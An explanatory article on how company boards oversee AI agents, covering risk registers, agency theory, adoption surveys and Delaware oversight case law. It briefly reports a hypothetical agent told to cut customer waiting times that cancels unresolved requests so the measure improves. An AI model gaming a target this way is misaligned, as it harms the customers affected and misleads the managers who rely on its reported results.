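# Board oversight of AI agents: risk registers, compliance reviews, reporting and audit

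## Boards, risk management and AI agents

Board oversight of AI agents means that a company's directors decide what AI systems may do in the company's name, find out what those systems have done, and change or withdraw the systems' authority when the results are unacceptable. An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and takes actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers and, less often, make payments. Directors cannot follow every action an agent takes, just as they have never followed every action of their employees. They rely on controls that companies developed for people, such as limits on authority, lists of risks, regular reports and audits. Most of the hard questions about overseeing agents concern how well these controls work for them.

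### What a board does and what it leaves to management

A board is the group of directors who are responsible for a company and oversee its managers. In Britain and the United States, shareholders elect the directors, and most directors of a large listed company hold no management job in it. The board appoints the chief executive, approves the strategy and budget, and decides how much risk the company will take. It may meet eight or ten times a year. Between meetings, management runs the company, meaning the chief executive and the people below. Germany and some other countries assign oversight and management to separate boards, but divide the work in roughly the same way.

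A delegation of authority connects the two levels. It is a written schedule of who may commit the company to what, and up to what amount. A store manager might sign contracts worth up to £10,000 and a divisional head up to £1 million, while buying another company needs the board's approval. Directors who delegate authority still have to watch how people use it. Company law supports this with a duty of oversight, which requires directors to try in good faith to have a reporting system and to respond to what it shows.

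The same split applies to AI. According to *The Board’s Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), an article by the international law firm A&O Shearman, the board oversees AI strategy, risk appetite and the allocation of key resources, and management puts these into practice. The firm advises directors to concentrate on commercially significant and higher-risk uses. This is sensible because no board could study every use, but directors then depend on managers to tell them which uses carry the higher risk.

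Boards do much of their detailed work in committees, small groups of directors who examine a subject and report to the full board. The audit committee oversees the company's financial statements, its relations with the outside accounting firm that checks them, and its internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch error and fraud. American stock-exchange rules require listed companies to have an audit committee of independent directors, and the UK's Corporate Governance Code recommends one. A risk committee looks further ahead, asking what could go wrong, how badly, and whether managers are keeping risks within the limits the board accepted. Large banks and insurers usually have a separate risk committee, while many other companies leave this work to the audit committee.

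An AI agent that makes payments concerns both the audit committee, because any wrong payments it has made are control failures, and the risk committee, because a software update could change how it behaves. Boards therefore need to decide which committee leads, or each may assume that the other is handling it.

Directors also use AI themselves. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) describes some who have it summarise board papers or argue against a proposed deal. This is a different question from overseeing the AI their company runs.

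### The machinery of risk management

Risk appetite is the amount and kind of risk that the board has decided to accept. A useful statement of it contains a number or a prohibition. For example, "no system may close a customer's account without a person's decision" is an instruction that someone can carry out and check, while "We have a low appetite for AI risk" gives a manager almost no guidance. In October 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, published examples of good practice with AI. They include a clear risk appetite that guides where and how a firm deploys AI, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA also found firms that had deployed AI tools before deciding who governed them, and these firms had no clear way to raise problems when risks emerged.

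A risk register lists a company's risks, each with an owner, a rating, controls and actions. Many companies score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A fire at the main warehouse might score 2 for likelihood and 5 for impact, for a total of 10. Sprinklers that cut the impact to 3 reduce the total to 6. This lower score is the residual risk, the risk that remains after controls, and the board should compare it with the company's risk appetite. The arithmetic is crude because the scores are rankings, not measurements. An AI inventory, which lists the AI systems in use, helps managers see which systems the register should cover.

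The compliance function works out which laws and rules apply to the business, turns them into policies and training, and checks whether people follow them. Its work differs from the rest of risk management because a board may not accept a certain level of lawbreaking the way it may accept a certain level of bad debts, even if the company can afford the fines.

The three lines model divides responsibilities to stop people from assessing their own work. The people who run an activity, such as customer service, form the first line and own its risks. Risk and compliance specialists form the second line, and they advise and check the first. Internal audit is the third. An AI agent works in the first line, but software cannot be held accountable for a risk, so a named manager must be.

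Internal audit tests controls independently of management and reports to the board's audit committee. Its staff might sample last quarter's refunds, determine which ones the company should have paid, and tell the committee how often the controls failed, but they do not approve refunds or design the refund process. The external auditor is a separate firm that mainly checks whether the company's accounts are right.

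### What makes an AI system an agent

*Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide for directors from the Australian law firm MinterEllison, distinguishes AI agents from AI systems in general, using definitions aligned with the Australian government's. An AI system produces outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, from the input it receives. An AI agent senses and responds to its surroundings and takes actions to achieve goals. It can plan several steps and use tools such as email, databases and other programs, often with little or no human involvement.

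Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a kettle arrived broken. A chatbot that only answers questions can explain the returns policy, but an employee then decides whether to pay. Fixed-rule software can pay without an employee, but only by applying a rule that a programmer wrote beforehand, such as refunding any item under £200 that is returned within 30 days. Anyone with access to the program can read that rule, and the same facts always produce the same result. An agent reads the message, looks up the order, perhaps asks for a photograph, decides on a refund, and sends the money. Because it doesn't need a rule written for each case, it can handle cases that nobody foresaw, but nobody can tell from reading its program what it will do with the next one. A&O Shearman makes the related point that agents are probabilistic machines that can break the rules their operators set.

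A product's label doesn't determine whether it is an agent in the sense used here. A "chatbot" with permission to issue refunds is an agent, but an "agent" that only drafts recommendations for an employee to accept or reject is not. Products can fall anywhere between these two examples, so Evans and colleagues suggest that companies classify each agent by its function, predictability, operating environment, access to systems and data, and autonomy, and reassess it when any of these changes materially.

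Three properties of agents matter especially to a board: an agent acts, a company can copy it, and its supplier can change it.

An AI agent acts on its own output, so a mistake can lead directly to a wrong payment, with no employee to catch it first. An agent can also cause problems without malfunctioning in any obvious way. Evans and colleagues give the example of an agent told to reduce customers' waiting times, which might begin cancelling unresolved requests. Waiting times would fall, and a manager who looked only at that measure would see an improvement.

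A company that wants to double its customer-service staff must recruit and train people over months, which gives managers time to discover what is going wrong. Companies hardly noticed this safeguard, and copying AI agents removes it, because doubling an agent's capacity takes little more than additional computing power. Evans and colleagues warn boards about this gap between the speed of deployment and the readiness of governance. Copies also share their faults. Four hundred clerks will misread a returns policy in many different ways, and some will notice the errors of others, whereas 400 copies of one agent are liable to misread it in the same way on the same day. Engineers call this common-cause failure, in which one shared fault produces many errors at once.

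The third property arises because most companies rent access to a model, the trained system at the core of the agent, from a supplier. Evans and colleagues note that suppliers may update these models without notice, and that the resulting changes in behaviour directly affect the company's operations. The maker of ordinary software can usually list what an update changes, but even the maker of a model can't list every change in its behaviour, so a test that the company ran in March may be a poor guide to how the agent behaves in June. Companies can negotiate over updates, and Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) lists them among the subjects receiving growing attention in AI contracts. However, Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises October guidance from the UK's competition regulator that, at least towards British consumers,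 using an outside supplier does not transfer responsibility for what an agent does.

### How widely companies use agents

The most detailed recent figures come from British finance. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the FCA and published on 26 October, received full responses from 105 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those firms had deployed what they regarded as AI agents, and a further 14% planned to do so within a year. The 80% figure overstates adoption because it includes systems that only support a human decision. A smaller share, 46%, had agents that carry out actions within preset rules, which is closer to the meaning of "agent" used above. Only 2%, about two firms, had agents with broad autonomy.

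Firms were most cautious where money or customers' interests were directly at stake. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, for tasks such as initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. Although 94% of the firms had company-wide AI policies, principles or standards, only around half reported ongoing monitoring. Legal 500 points out that these survey results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector.

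Outside finance, the evidence is thinner. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people conducted in May and June for the consultancy McKinsey. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling up agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year before. The share stayed at 22% among those at smaller organisations. Respondents were describing their own employers, and McKinsey sells advice on AI, but the difference between large and small organisations is wide enough to take seriously.

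The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) interviewed 3,503 British businesses between January and April. The share using at least one AI technology was 32%, twice that of the previous year, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026). That figure covers AI of every kind, so the share using agents in early 2026 cannot have been higher. Agents are therefore already a concern for the boards of large companies, but still a future one for many others.

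### A refund agent

The example used throughout is an invented retailer that uses an agent to decide customers' refund requests. The agent decides 40,000 requests a day, averaging £50 each, for a total of £2 million a day. It may pay refunds of up to £200 on its own, and an employee handles larger requests. It wrongly approves 0.5% of the requests it decides, or 200 a day. If those requests are of average size, the retailer loses £10,000 a day, or about £3.65 million a year.

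A clerk who spent five minutes on each request would decide about a hundred in a working day, so the agent does the work of about 400 clerks. If the clerks wrongly approved 1% of requests, the retailer would lose £20,000 a day in bad refunds, on top of paying their wages. A board could therefore reasonably accept the agent's losses, and in doing so it would be setting a risk appetite. The customer-service director, as owner of the risk, would record the expected loss and the controls in the risk register.

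However, the decision depends on the 0.5% figure remaining accurate. If the supplier updates the model and the rate of wrong approvals rises to 5%, the loss becomes £100,000 a day. Over the roughly 90 days between quarterly reports, the retailer would lose £9 million instead of the £900,000 the board expected, even if the agent never exceeded its £200 limit. The 0.5% also excludes customers whom the agent wrongly refuses. The retailer keeps their refunds, so a report that tracked only money lost would miss these customers, even those legally entitled to be paid.

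## Why boards monitor managers, and how theory says they should

A retailer's board may tolerate some wrong refunds because preventing every one would cost more than the refunds do. This reasoning comes from work economists did on managers in the 1970s. The underlying problem is that shareholders own a large company but managers run it, so a manager who wastes money is mostly wasting other people's. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means documented this separation of ownership and control in 1932. According to *The Invention of Corporate Governance* (Ma and Shleifer, 2025), Berle and Means worried most about self-dealing, in which managers enrich themselves at the company's expense, and looked to the law to stop it. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling focused on managers' perks and put more weight on private remedies such as financial incentives. Much of the later theory of boards builds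 on Jensen and Meckling's account of what the separation costs.

### Agency cost

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) begins with a founder who owns her whole company. If she spends £100,000 on a grander office than the business needs, she bears the full cost, so she does it only if the office is worth that much to her. If she sells 90% of the shares and stays on as manager, the same office costs her £10,000, and she may well buy it, although her character hasn't changed. Investors expect this and pay less for the shares, so the founder bears the cost herself and has a reason to accept supervision.

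Economists call the founder in this position an agent, in the old sense of a person who acts for someone else. Agency cost is what owners lose because those who act for them have other aims or other information. Jensen and Meckling divide it into parts:

agency cost = monitoring cost + bonding cost + residual loss

Monitoring cost is what the owners spend on watching and restraining the manager through audits, budgets and limits on authority. Bonding cost is what the manager spends to reassure them, for example by paying for an audit of her own accounts or signing a contract that bars her from outside business. Residual loss is what the owners still lose, despite both, when the manager's decisions differ from those that would have served them best.

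More monitoring should reduce residual loss. If m is the amount spent on monitoring and L(m) is the loss that remains, then, leaving bonding aside, the owners want to minimise m + L(m). If L falls steeply at first and then flattens, because monitors catch the easy problems first, the minimum is where L′(m) = −1, meaning that the last pound spent on monitoring prevents one pound of loss.

Suppose a company that spends m on monitoring loses L(m) = 100/(1 + m), with both amounts in thousands of pounds a year. Without monitoring, it loses £100,000. If it spends £9,000, the loss drops to £10,000, for a total of £19,000, which is the lowest total possible. Spending £19,000 would halve the loss to £5,000 but raise the total to £24,000. Cutting the loss to £1,000 would take £99,000 of monitoring, and the total would be £100,000, the same as with no monitoring. The best level of loss is therefore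 above zero, so a board may find some waste even when it monitors enough. If it never hears of any, it has either overspent or isn't looking properly.

The formula is hard to use because nobody can draw L(m) for a real company, which would require knowing the size of undetected losses. It also includes only the owners' losses, so harm to customers or employees counts only when it leads to a fine, a lawsuit or lost sales for the company. In addition, the duty of oversight sets a minimum that directors may not go below to cut costs.

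### Four steps of a decision

*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) addresses who should monitor by breaking a decision into four steps. Initiation is drawing up a proposal. Ratification is choosing which proposals go ahead, and it protects the owners only if someone other than the proposer does it. Implementation is carrying out the chosen proposals. Monitoring is measuring how well the people responsible performed and rewarding them accordingly.

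Fama and Jensen argue that managers should initiate and implement decisions because of what they know. Much of the knowledge that a decision needs is detailed and hard to pass on, such as which machines keep breaking down or which customer is about to leave. But managers do not bear most of the financial consequences, so they may prefer projects that suit themselves. Shareholders bear most of them, but there are too many shareholders to take part in each decision, and most lack the expertise. They therefore leave ratification and monitoring to a board.

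For example, a manufacturer's head of packaging might propose a new £40 million factory. She knows the customers and the old plant's faults far better than any director. She also stands to gain if her division grows, and she won't have to repay the shareholders if the factory fails. Before voting, the directors ask finance staff who don't report to her to test the sales forecast. They find that a third of the forecast sales depend on a contract the customer hasn't signed. The board approves the factory on condition that the customer signs first and that the division gets new approval for any overrun above £2 million. The board then leaves the building of the factory to the division, because running the project takes the same local knowledge as planning it.

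Two years later the board compares the results with the proposal. The factory cost £41 million, within the limit, but it is running at 60% of capacity instead of the promised 85%. The directors may decide not to cut the division head's bonus if orders have fallen across the industry, but they may dismiss her if she knew the big customer was in trouble and didn't tell them.

Ratification and monitoring compensate for each other's weaknesses. Ratification happens before the company spends the money, but it relies on forecasts, which monitoring can later check against results. Monitoring comes too late to get the £41 million back, but a manager who expects someone to check her figures in two years has a reason to write a more honest forecast today, which makes ratification work better.

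A board can't ratify every decision, so Fama and Jensen expect the same separation to be repeated down the hierarchy, with a division head approving a plant manager's requests and a plant manager approving a foreman's. Accountants apply a version of it when they recommend that whoever sends out the bills should not also receive or record the payments. People who work together also learn much about one another's failings with little effort, and a competitive workplace gives them reasons to report what they learn. Fama and Jensen call this informal process mutual monitoring, and they think a board needs access to the information it produces. An owner-managed bakery can do without most of these controls because the owner bears the losses from their own bad decisions.

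Fama and Jensen's evidence is mostly that large law and accounting partnerships, mutual insurers and non-profit organisations all have some sort of board at the top, as listed companies do. They infer that the arrangement survives because it keeps agency costs down. Partnerships are a fairly good test of this, and a better one than listed companies, because partners have more freedom to organise themselves differently, whereas company law generally obliges listed companies to have directors. Even so, boards could have lasted a long time without being the best arrangement available.

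### The monitoring board

American company law in the 1970s still described directors as managing the business. In *The Structure of the Corporation* (1976), the law professor Melvin Eisenberg found that practice was very different. The boards of large companies normally didn't select the officers, set policy or manage the business. In many companies executives withheld whole categories of information from the directors, and most of what the directors did receive came from the people whose performance they had to judge.

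Eisenberg proposed giving the board a smaller job that part-time directors could do. They would choose the chief executive and other top executives, monitor their results, and replace them when the results were poor. For this to work, directors would need to be independent of the executives and receive information that the executives did not control. This model is called the monitoring board, and most later corporate governance rules assume something like it.

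Gordon (2006), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, connects the rise of the idea that boards should monitor managers with two failures of the 1970s. When the railway company Penn Central collapsed, it emerged that its board had not been monitoring performance. Then, in the "questionable payments" scandal, many American companies were found to have been paying bribes. Few of their outside directors had known, partly because the company records were false. In 1976 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, persuaded the New York Stock Exchange to require an audit committee of independent directors.

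Scholars disagreed about whom the monitors should serve. Soderquist, a law professor who reviewed Eisenberg's book in 1977, thought large shareholders already pushed managers too hard for profit. He wanted companies to have a legal duty to consider employees, customers and local communities as well, and wanted those groups to be able to enforce it in court.

Fama and Jensen differed from Eisenberg on who should sit on the board. They expected the most influential directors to be the company's top managers, who have the information. Outside directors would settle disputes among these managers and set their pay. If such a board failed the shareholders, a hostile bidder could buy the company and remove the board. Their board already has the information that Eisenberg's independent board must obtain, but it needs a way to stay independent. Later theorists addressed the problem of information.

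### Formal and real authority

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A board that approves whatever the chief executive proposes has only formal authority. Aghion and Tirole explain why sensible directors might behave this way.

In their model a manager looks into several possible projects and learns what each would yield with probability e, which rises with his effort. The board makes its own inquiries and learns the same with probability E. An informed board picks the project that is best for the company, worth B. If only the manager is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth αB to the company on average. The number α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far his interests coincide with the company's. If neither is informed,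 nothing happens. Before subtracting the cost of its own inquiries, the board can expect

EB + (1 − E)eαB

Suppose B is £10 million, α is 0.6 and e is 0.8, and busy directors fully investigate one proposal in ten, so that E is 0.1. The first term is £1 million and the second is £4.32 million. Directors who refused to approve anything they hadn't fully investigated would lose the £4.32 million. They do better to rubber-stamp the manager's other proposals, even though the manager's favourite is worth £4 million less on average than the best project.

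Telling directors to work harder is only a partial answer, because it weakens the manager's incentive to become informed. He gets his favourite project, and the private benefit b that comes with it, only when the board is uninformed, so his gain from becoming better informed is proportional to (1 − E)b and shrinks as E rises. If the board raised E to 0.5 and the manager kept e the same, the board's expected gain would rise from £5.32 million to £7.4 million. If he responded by letting e fall to 0.3, the board's expected gain would be only £5.9 million, and the directors would still have to find the extra time.

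When superiors are overloaded or a decision is urgent, they have less time to learn about each matter, so real authority moves to their subordinates. Aghion and Tirole mention directors who get involved only when the annual report arrives, and who then usually have to accept it. This seriously qualifies Fama and Jensen's scheme, because separating ratification from initiation protects shareholders only when the people ratifying know enough to reject a proposal.

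### Why a tougher board may hear less

Directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know, and he can decide how much to tell them. Adams and Ferreira (2005) model that choice in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. In their model, the board advises the chief executive, which he welcomes, and monitors him, which he dislikes because the directors may impose a project he doesn't want. The board does both jobs better when it is well informed.

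In the model, shareholders first choose how independent the board will be. The chief executive then learns something about the company's prospects and decides whether to tell the board. Next, the directors gather their own information and choose how intensively to monitor, which determines how likely they are to take control of the decision. If they don't take control, the chief executive makes the decision after hearing their advice. For example, a chief executive planning to expand into Brazil might know that the local partner is short of cash. If he tells the board, a director who has worked there may suggest a way around the problem, but the board may also cancel the plan. He expects more independent directors to monitor more intensively, so if the board is independent enough, he keeps the news to himself. Shareholders can therefore do better with a somewhat less independent board.

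Adams and Ferreira argue that punishing a chief executive for concealing information may not work, because directors spend so little time in the company that they may not know what is missing. They also suggest separating the board's advisory and monitoring roles, as countries with a supervisory board and a management board do, so that the chief executive can take advice without giving his monitors information they could use against him.

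The argument is weakest where directors have other sources of information. The model assumes a fixed probability that only the chief executive has the important information, and its results depend on his power to withhold it. A company can lower that probability by having internal auditors report directly to the audit committee, since he gains little by concealing a problem if the auditors will find it anyway.

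### Evidence on outside directors

These theories imply that independent directors should help when they can easily learn about the company, and may do harm when they can't. This is hard to test because companies choose their own boards. A company in trouble may appoint more outsiders, and a simple comparison would then make the outsiders look like the cause of the trouble. In *When are outside directors effective?*, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) avoided much of this problem by studying a change in the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required American listed companies to have fully independent audit committees, and stock-exchange rules soon required most of the board to be independent too. Some companies already complied, while others had to change for reasons unrelated to their own performance.

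The effect sizes come from an earlier draft, Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2007), and the published figures may differ. The draft covers 2,897 companies between 1996 and 2005. In 2000, 36% of them did not meet the audit-committee rule that was introduced later. To estimate how hard each company was for an outsider to understand, the economists used the number of stock analysts who followed it, how far the analysts' profit forecasts missed, and how much those forecasts differed from one another. They then compared changes in performance from 2000 to 2005.

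On average, adding outside directors had no reliable effect. The average concealed two opposite results, shown here for an increase of ten percentage points in the outsiders' share of the board:

| Change in performance, 2000–2005 | Information cheap to get | Information costly to get |
|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | up 2.9 percentage points | down 3.9 percentage points |
| Market value relative to book value of assets | up 19% | down 31% |
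| Total share return | up 88 percentage points | down 69 percentage points |

The direction is what the theory predicts, and it held up under most of the alternative measures the economists tried, but the sizes are hard to believe. The average board had ten members, so ten percentage points is a single director, and one director is unlikely to add 88 points to a company's share return. The method may partly explain these sizes. The main regression allows information cost to matter only through its interaction with board changes, so if closely followed companies did better in those five years for some other reason, the estimated effect of directors could include that difference. Sarbanes-Oxley also changed much else, including accounting oversight and financial disclosure, and these changes may not have affected all companies equally.

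Other studies complicate the average result. Tosun, in *Changes in Corporate Governance*, compared American companies between 1998 and 2009 and found that return on assets and sales growth fell at those that had to make their boards more independent. But the results in Armstrong's *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?* suggest that companies can become more transparent to suit a new board. If so, companies partly control how hard it is for directors to get information, and directors who find it too hard can press management to make it easier. Independence seems to be worth little to a board that can't get information, though its exact value is unknown.

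### The case for trusting managers

Lex Donaldson and James Davis set out stewardship theory in 1991, rejecting the view of managers that most of this work starts from. They argued that many executives want to do the job well, care about the company's success and take pride in responsibility, and that such managers need discretion more than supervision. A board might therefore let the chief executive chair it as well, which agency theorists distrust because it puts the person under review in charge of the reviewers. In 1997 Davis, Donaldson and David Schoorman added that a steward who is treated as a suspect may grow frustrated and start behaving as the controls assume he will.

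The usual reply is that a board can't tell in advance whether it has hired a steward or an opportunist, and trusting an opportunist, who can ruin the company, is a worse mistake than annoying a steward with needless checks. Well-meaning managers also need monitoring, because they misjudge markets and become too attached to their own projects. And an honest manager may want an audit because it is the cheapest way to prove her honesty. The audit is then a bonding cost in Jensen and Meckling's sense.

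The reply justifies some monitoring but does not answer the point about frustration. If heavy supervision makes good managers worse, L(m) stops falling at some level of m and begins to rise. The best amount of monitoring is then lower than an agency theorist would guess, and it depends on the people involved. It would be zero only if even light checks did more harm than good, and large companies that handle other people's money rarely risk going without checks.

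### What the theory takes for granted

Most of this reasoning depends on three assumptions, which are usually close enough to true of human managers that nobody needs to mention them.

One assumption behind board oversight is that the important decisions are few enough for the board to ratify. A board can examine a proposal for a £40 million factory because such proposals come up only a few times a year, and it can leave smaller decisions to managers because each one matters little. Aghion and Tirole show that as the number of decisions grows, the board keeps the right to approve them, but control passes to whoever prepares the proposals.

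The theory also assumes that managers respond to pay and the threat of dismissal. Monitoring, as Fama and Jensen define it, includes handing out rewards, and the division head writes an honest forecast because she cares about her bonus and her job. Even stewardship theory assumes that managers care about something, such as their colleagues' respect. If they didn't, the board could still learn what went wrong by measuring performance, but the prospect of being measured would no longer improve anyone's behaviour.

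Finally, different managers' errors are largely independent. If 100 managers each have a 5% chance of making a £1 million mistake in a given year, the expected loss is £5 million. When their mistakes are independent, the actual loss will usually be within a few million pounds of that, and a loss of £15 million would be very unlikely. If either all of them make the same mistake or none do, the expected loss is still £5 million, but there is a 5% chance of losing £100 million. Minimising m + L(m) on expected losses treats the two cases as identical, though only the second could wipe out the company. Independent errors also make mutual monitoring possible, since a colleague who doesn't share a misunderstanding can notice it.

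An AI agent puts all three assumptions in doubt, because it may decide thousands of cases a day, has no salary or career to lose, and can make the same mistake across many copies.

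## The legal duty to oversee

An economist would advise a board to keep spending on monitoring until the next pound prevents less than a pound of loss. Company law mostly leaves that calculation to the directors, but it sets a minimum, and directors who fall below it may have to repay the company's losses themselves. Delaware has the most developed law on this minimum. Many of America's largest companies register there, and its Court of Chancery, a business court without juries, hears many of the disputes about their directors. Delaware's judges developed the duty of oversight in cases about payments to doctors, contaminated ice cream and faulty aircraft. They have not yet applied it to the oversight of AI agents, so a lawyer advising a board on agents has to reason from those cases.

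### The duty to have a reporting system

Delaware directors once had good reason to think they did not have to look for wrongdoing. In *Graham v. Allis-Chalmers* (1963), the Delaware Supreme Court cleared directors whose subordinates had broken antitrust law. It held that directors with no cause for suspicion did not have to run a "system of espionage" to find out what employees were doing.

Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, read that decision much more narrowly. Caremark was a healthcare company with about 7,000 employees and ninety branches. It paid doctors for advice and research, and some of those doctors prescribed its treatments. Federal law prohibited payments for referring patients on government health programmes. Soon after a federal grand jury indicted the company in August 1994, shareholders brought a derivative suit, which is a suit on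 the company's behalf in which any damages go to the company. They argued that the directors should have supervised employees better. The company later pleaded guilty to mail fraud, and its fines and other payments came to about $250 million.

The judge, William Allen, only had to decide whether to approve a settlement, and he thought the shareholders' claims were extremely weak. The company had an internal audit plan and written rules on contracts with doctors, and experts had told the board that its practices were contestable but lawful. Allen still used the case to explain directors' duty to oversee. They must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a reporting system they consider adequate, which gives them timely information about legal compliance and business performance. He reasoned that a board can't supervise without information. He also pointed to new federal sentencing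 guidelines, which had raised the penalties for corporate crime and rewarded companies that detected and reported it. He let each board decide how detailed its system should be and accepted that no system would prevent every violation. If directors didn't know about the lawbreaking, only a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight would show a lack of good faith.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), a suit against directors of the bank AmSouth, and set out two grounds of liability. In a no-system claim, shareholders must show the directors utterly failed to set up any reporting system or controls. In a red-flag claim, they must show the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, for example by ignoring a warning of serious lawbreaking. Either way, according to the passage of the judgment quoted in Compliance Week, the directors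 must have known they were not doing their duty.

### Why negligence is not enough

Most poor oversight falls outside this test. Under Delaware law, a director breaches the duty of care by being careless and the duty of loyalty by acting in bad faith, and *Stone* placed failures of oversight under loyalty. Section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's company statute allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith. Large companies commonly have such a clause, so shareholders who prove only that the directors were careless will usually recover nothing from them.

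Even gross negligence does not amount to bad faith. Zurn (2026) explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that gross negligence in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness. Bad faith requires directors to disregard their responsibilities deliberately.

Suppose the retailer with the refund agent is a Delaware company. If its directors study the quarterly error rate but fail to notice that the sample is too small, they have been careless. If they have never arranged to receive any information about a system that decides £2 million of refund requests a day, shareholders have the beginnings of a no-system claim. If they learn that the agent is refusing refunds the law requires and don't ask what anyone is doing about it, they are ignoring a red flag.

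Allen defended the high standard on the grounds that judges and juries are poorly placed to second-guess business decisions, and that capable people would decline to be directors if an honest mistake could ruin them. One objection is that a test based on knowledge rewards directors for not finding out. The no-system claim partly answers this, because a board that sets up no way to learn of problems hasn't tried to oversee the company.

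### Central risks and the duties of officers

For two decades these claims almost always failed early. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which followed a deadly listeria outbreak in Blue Bell ice cream, made no-system claims more realistic. The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim against the directors, but the Supreme Court revived it because the company had lacked a monitoring system that could have prevented the outbreak, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-‘Marchand’ Caselaw* (2022). In a passage quoted by Delaware Lawyer (2020), the judges still accepted that they defer to boards that make the required effort, even when illegal or harmful activity goes undetected. But they expected that effort to cover the risks most central to the business, which lawyers call mission-critical risks. A food company's general reports on sales and operations don't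 show that its directors were trying to oversee food safety.

In 2023 the Court of Chancery held in the *McDonald's* case that officers, the senior managers who run the company, also owe a duty of oversight. The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, says the ruling made this clear, and its author was concerned that more lawsuits would follow. An officer's duty generally covers the officer's own area. At the retailer, the customer-service director would have to watch for serious problems with the refund agent and report them upwards, and could be liable for hiding them even if the board knew nothing.

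### Three recent rulings

Judges usually decide these cases on a motion to dismiss, before anyone has tested the evidence. They assume the shareholders' detailed allegations are true and ask whether those facts could amount to bad faith. In a derivative suit, the shareholders must also show that the board couldn't decide impartially whether the company should sue, for instance because too many directors face a substantial risk of liability. If a claim survives, the shareholders get access to more evidence and the directors face pressure to settle, but the court hasn't found that the directors did anything wrong.

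Teligent, a drug company, went bankrupt, and the administrator of its bankruptcy plan sued its former directors and officers over failures to comply with drug regulations. On 2 September 2025 the court let most of the case go ahead. According to a summary on Mondaq, the complaint described a long period in which Teligent had no board committee for regulatory compliance and no rule requiring managers to report compliance problems to the board. Managers sometimes mentioned them, but the court held that a system in which management decides whether and when to report does not meet the legal minimum. The court dismissed the claim that directors had ignored red flags because, although they had received regulators' warning letters, they apparently hadn't been fully aware of what the letters meant. It allowed the claims against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer but dismissed those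 against the finance chief, who wasn't responsible for drug compliance. The administrator's task was easier than that of most shareholders who bring such claims, because the company itself was suing and he didn't have to show that the board was unable to decide impartially whether to sue.

In January 2026 the court allowed claims against some directors and officers of eXp World, a property brokerage. The shareholders allege that the defendants failed to respond in good faith to reports of sexual assault, and that the chief executive concealed reports and kept accused estate agents for the revenue they brought in. As Mondaq describes the decision, a nominal response that leaves the problem in place may not be enough.

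The Boeing decision of 13 August 2026 went the other way. A door plug panel had blown off a 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet because workers removed four bolts during a repair and didn't replace them. Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers, and their complaint included 95 pages of alleged red flags from three years of board papers. The judge, Morgan Zurn, dismissed the suit. She found that the directors had discussed aircraft safety at every meeting. Their safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years and received risk register reports as well as prompt accounts of serious incidents. She wrote that treating the volume of these reports as evidence of disloyalty would use a best practice against the people who followed it.

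Zurn also examined the warnings, and treated inexperienced workers and late parts as business risks. Directors had received reports that regulators had taken action against Boeing, but the reports left out that the action concerned missing records of removed parts. Debris left inside aircraft was a safety problem, but it hadn't caused the blowout. The warning that came closest to a red flag was about "stamping", in which workers wrongly certify that they have completed a step. In 2023 the directors learned that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that efforts to fix it had brought no meaningful improvement. Zurn still didn't see a red flag, because managers had investigated the causes, retrained staff and simplified instructions.

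Under Zurn's test, a red flag must point so clearly to lawbreaking or serious harm that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty, and it must be closely connected to the harm that followed. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) concludes that boards should assign responsibility for critical risks and record how they dealt with them. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* reflects some lawyers' view that the law has changed. The change looks modest, since Zurn took nearly every part of her test from earlier rulings.

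Teligent's directors heard about compliance only when managers chose to tell them, while Boeing's received scheduled updates. A board that learns about its company's AI agents only when the technology chief has something to announce is closer to Teligent's position. But a board can satisfy the court without making its company safe. Boeing's safety committee existed because the company had settled an earlier oversight suit over two crashes that killed 346 people. Federal investigators traced the door plug blowout to systemic production failures that occurred while the committee was active.

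### No ruling yet on AI

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (May 2026) wrote that no Delaware court had decided a claim that directors failed to oversee AI risk. That still appears to be true. Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog lists legal news each business day, and its lists from 25 October to 23 November 2026 include no such ruling. The closest item, a Delaware challenge to Meta's plan to raise capital for AI, seems to concern financing rather than oversight.

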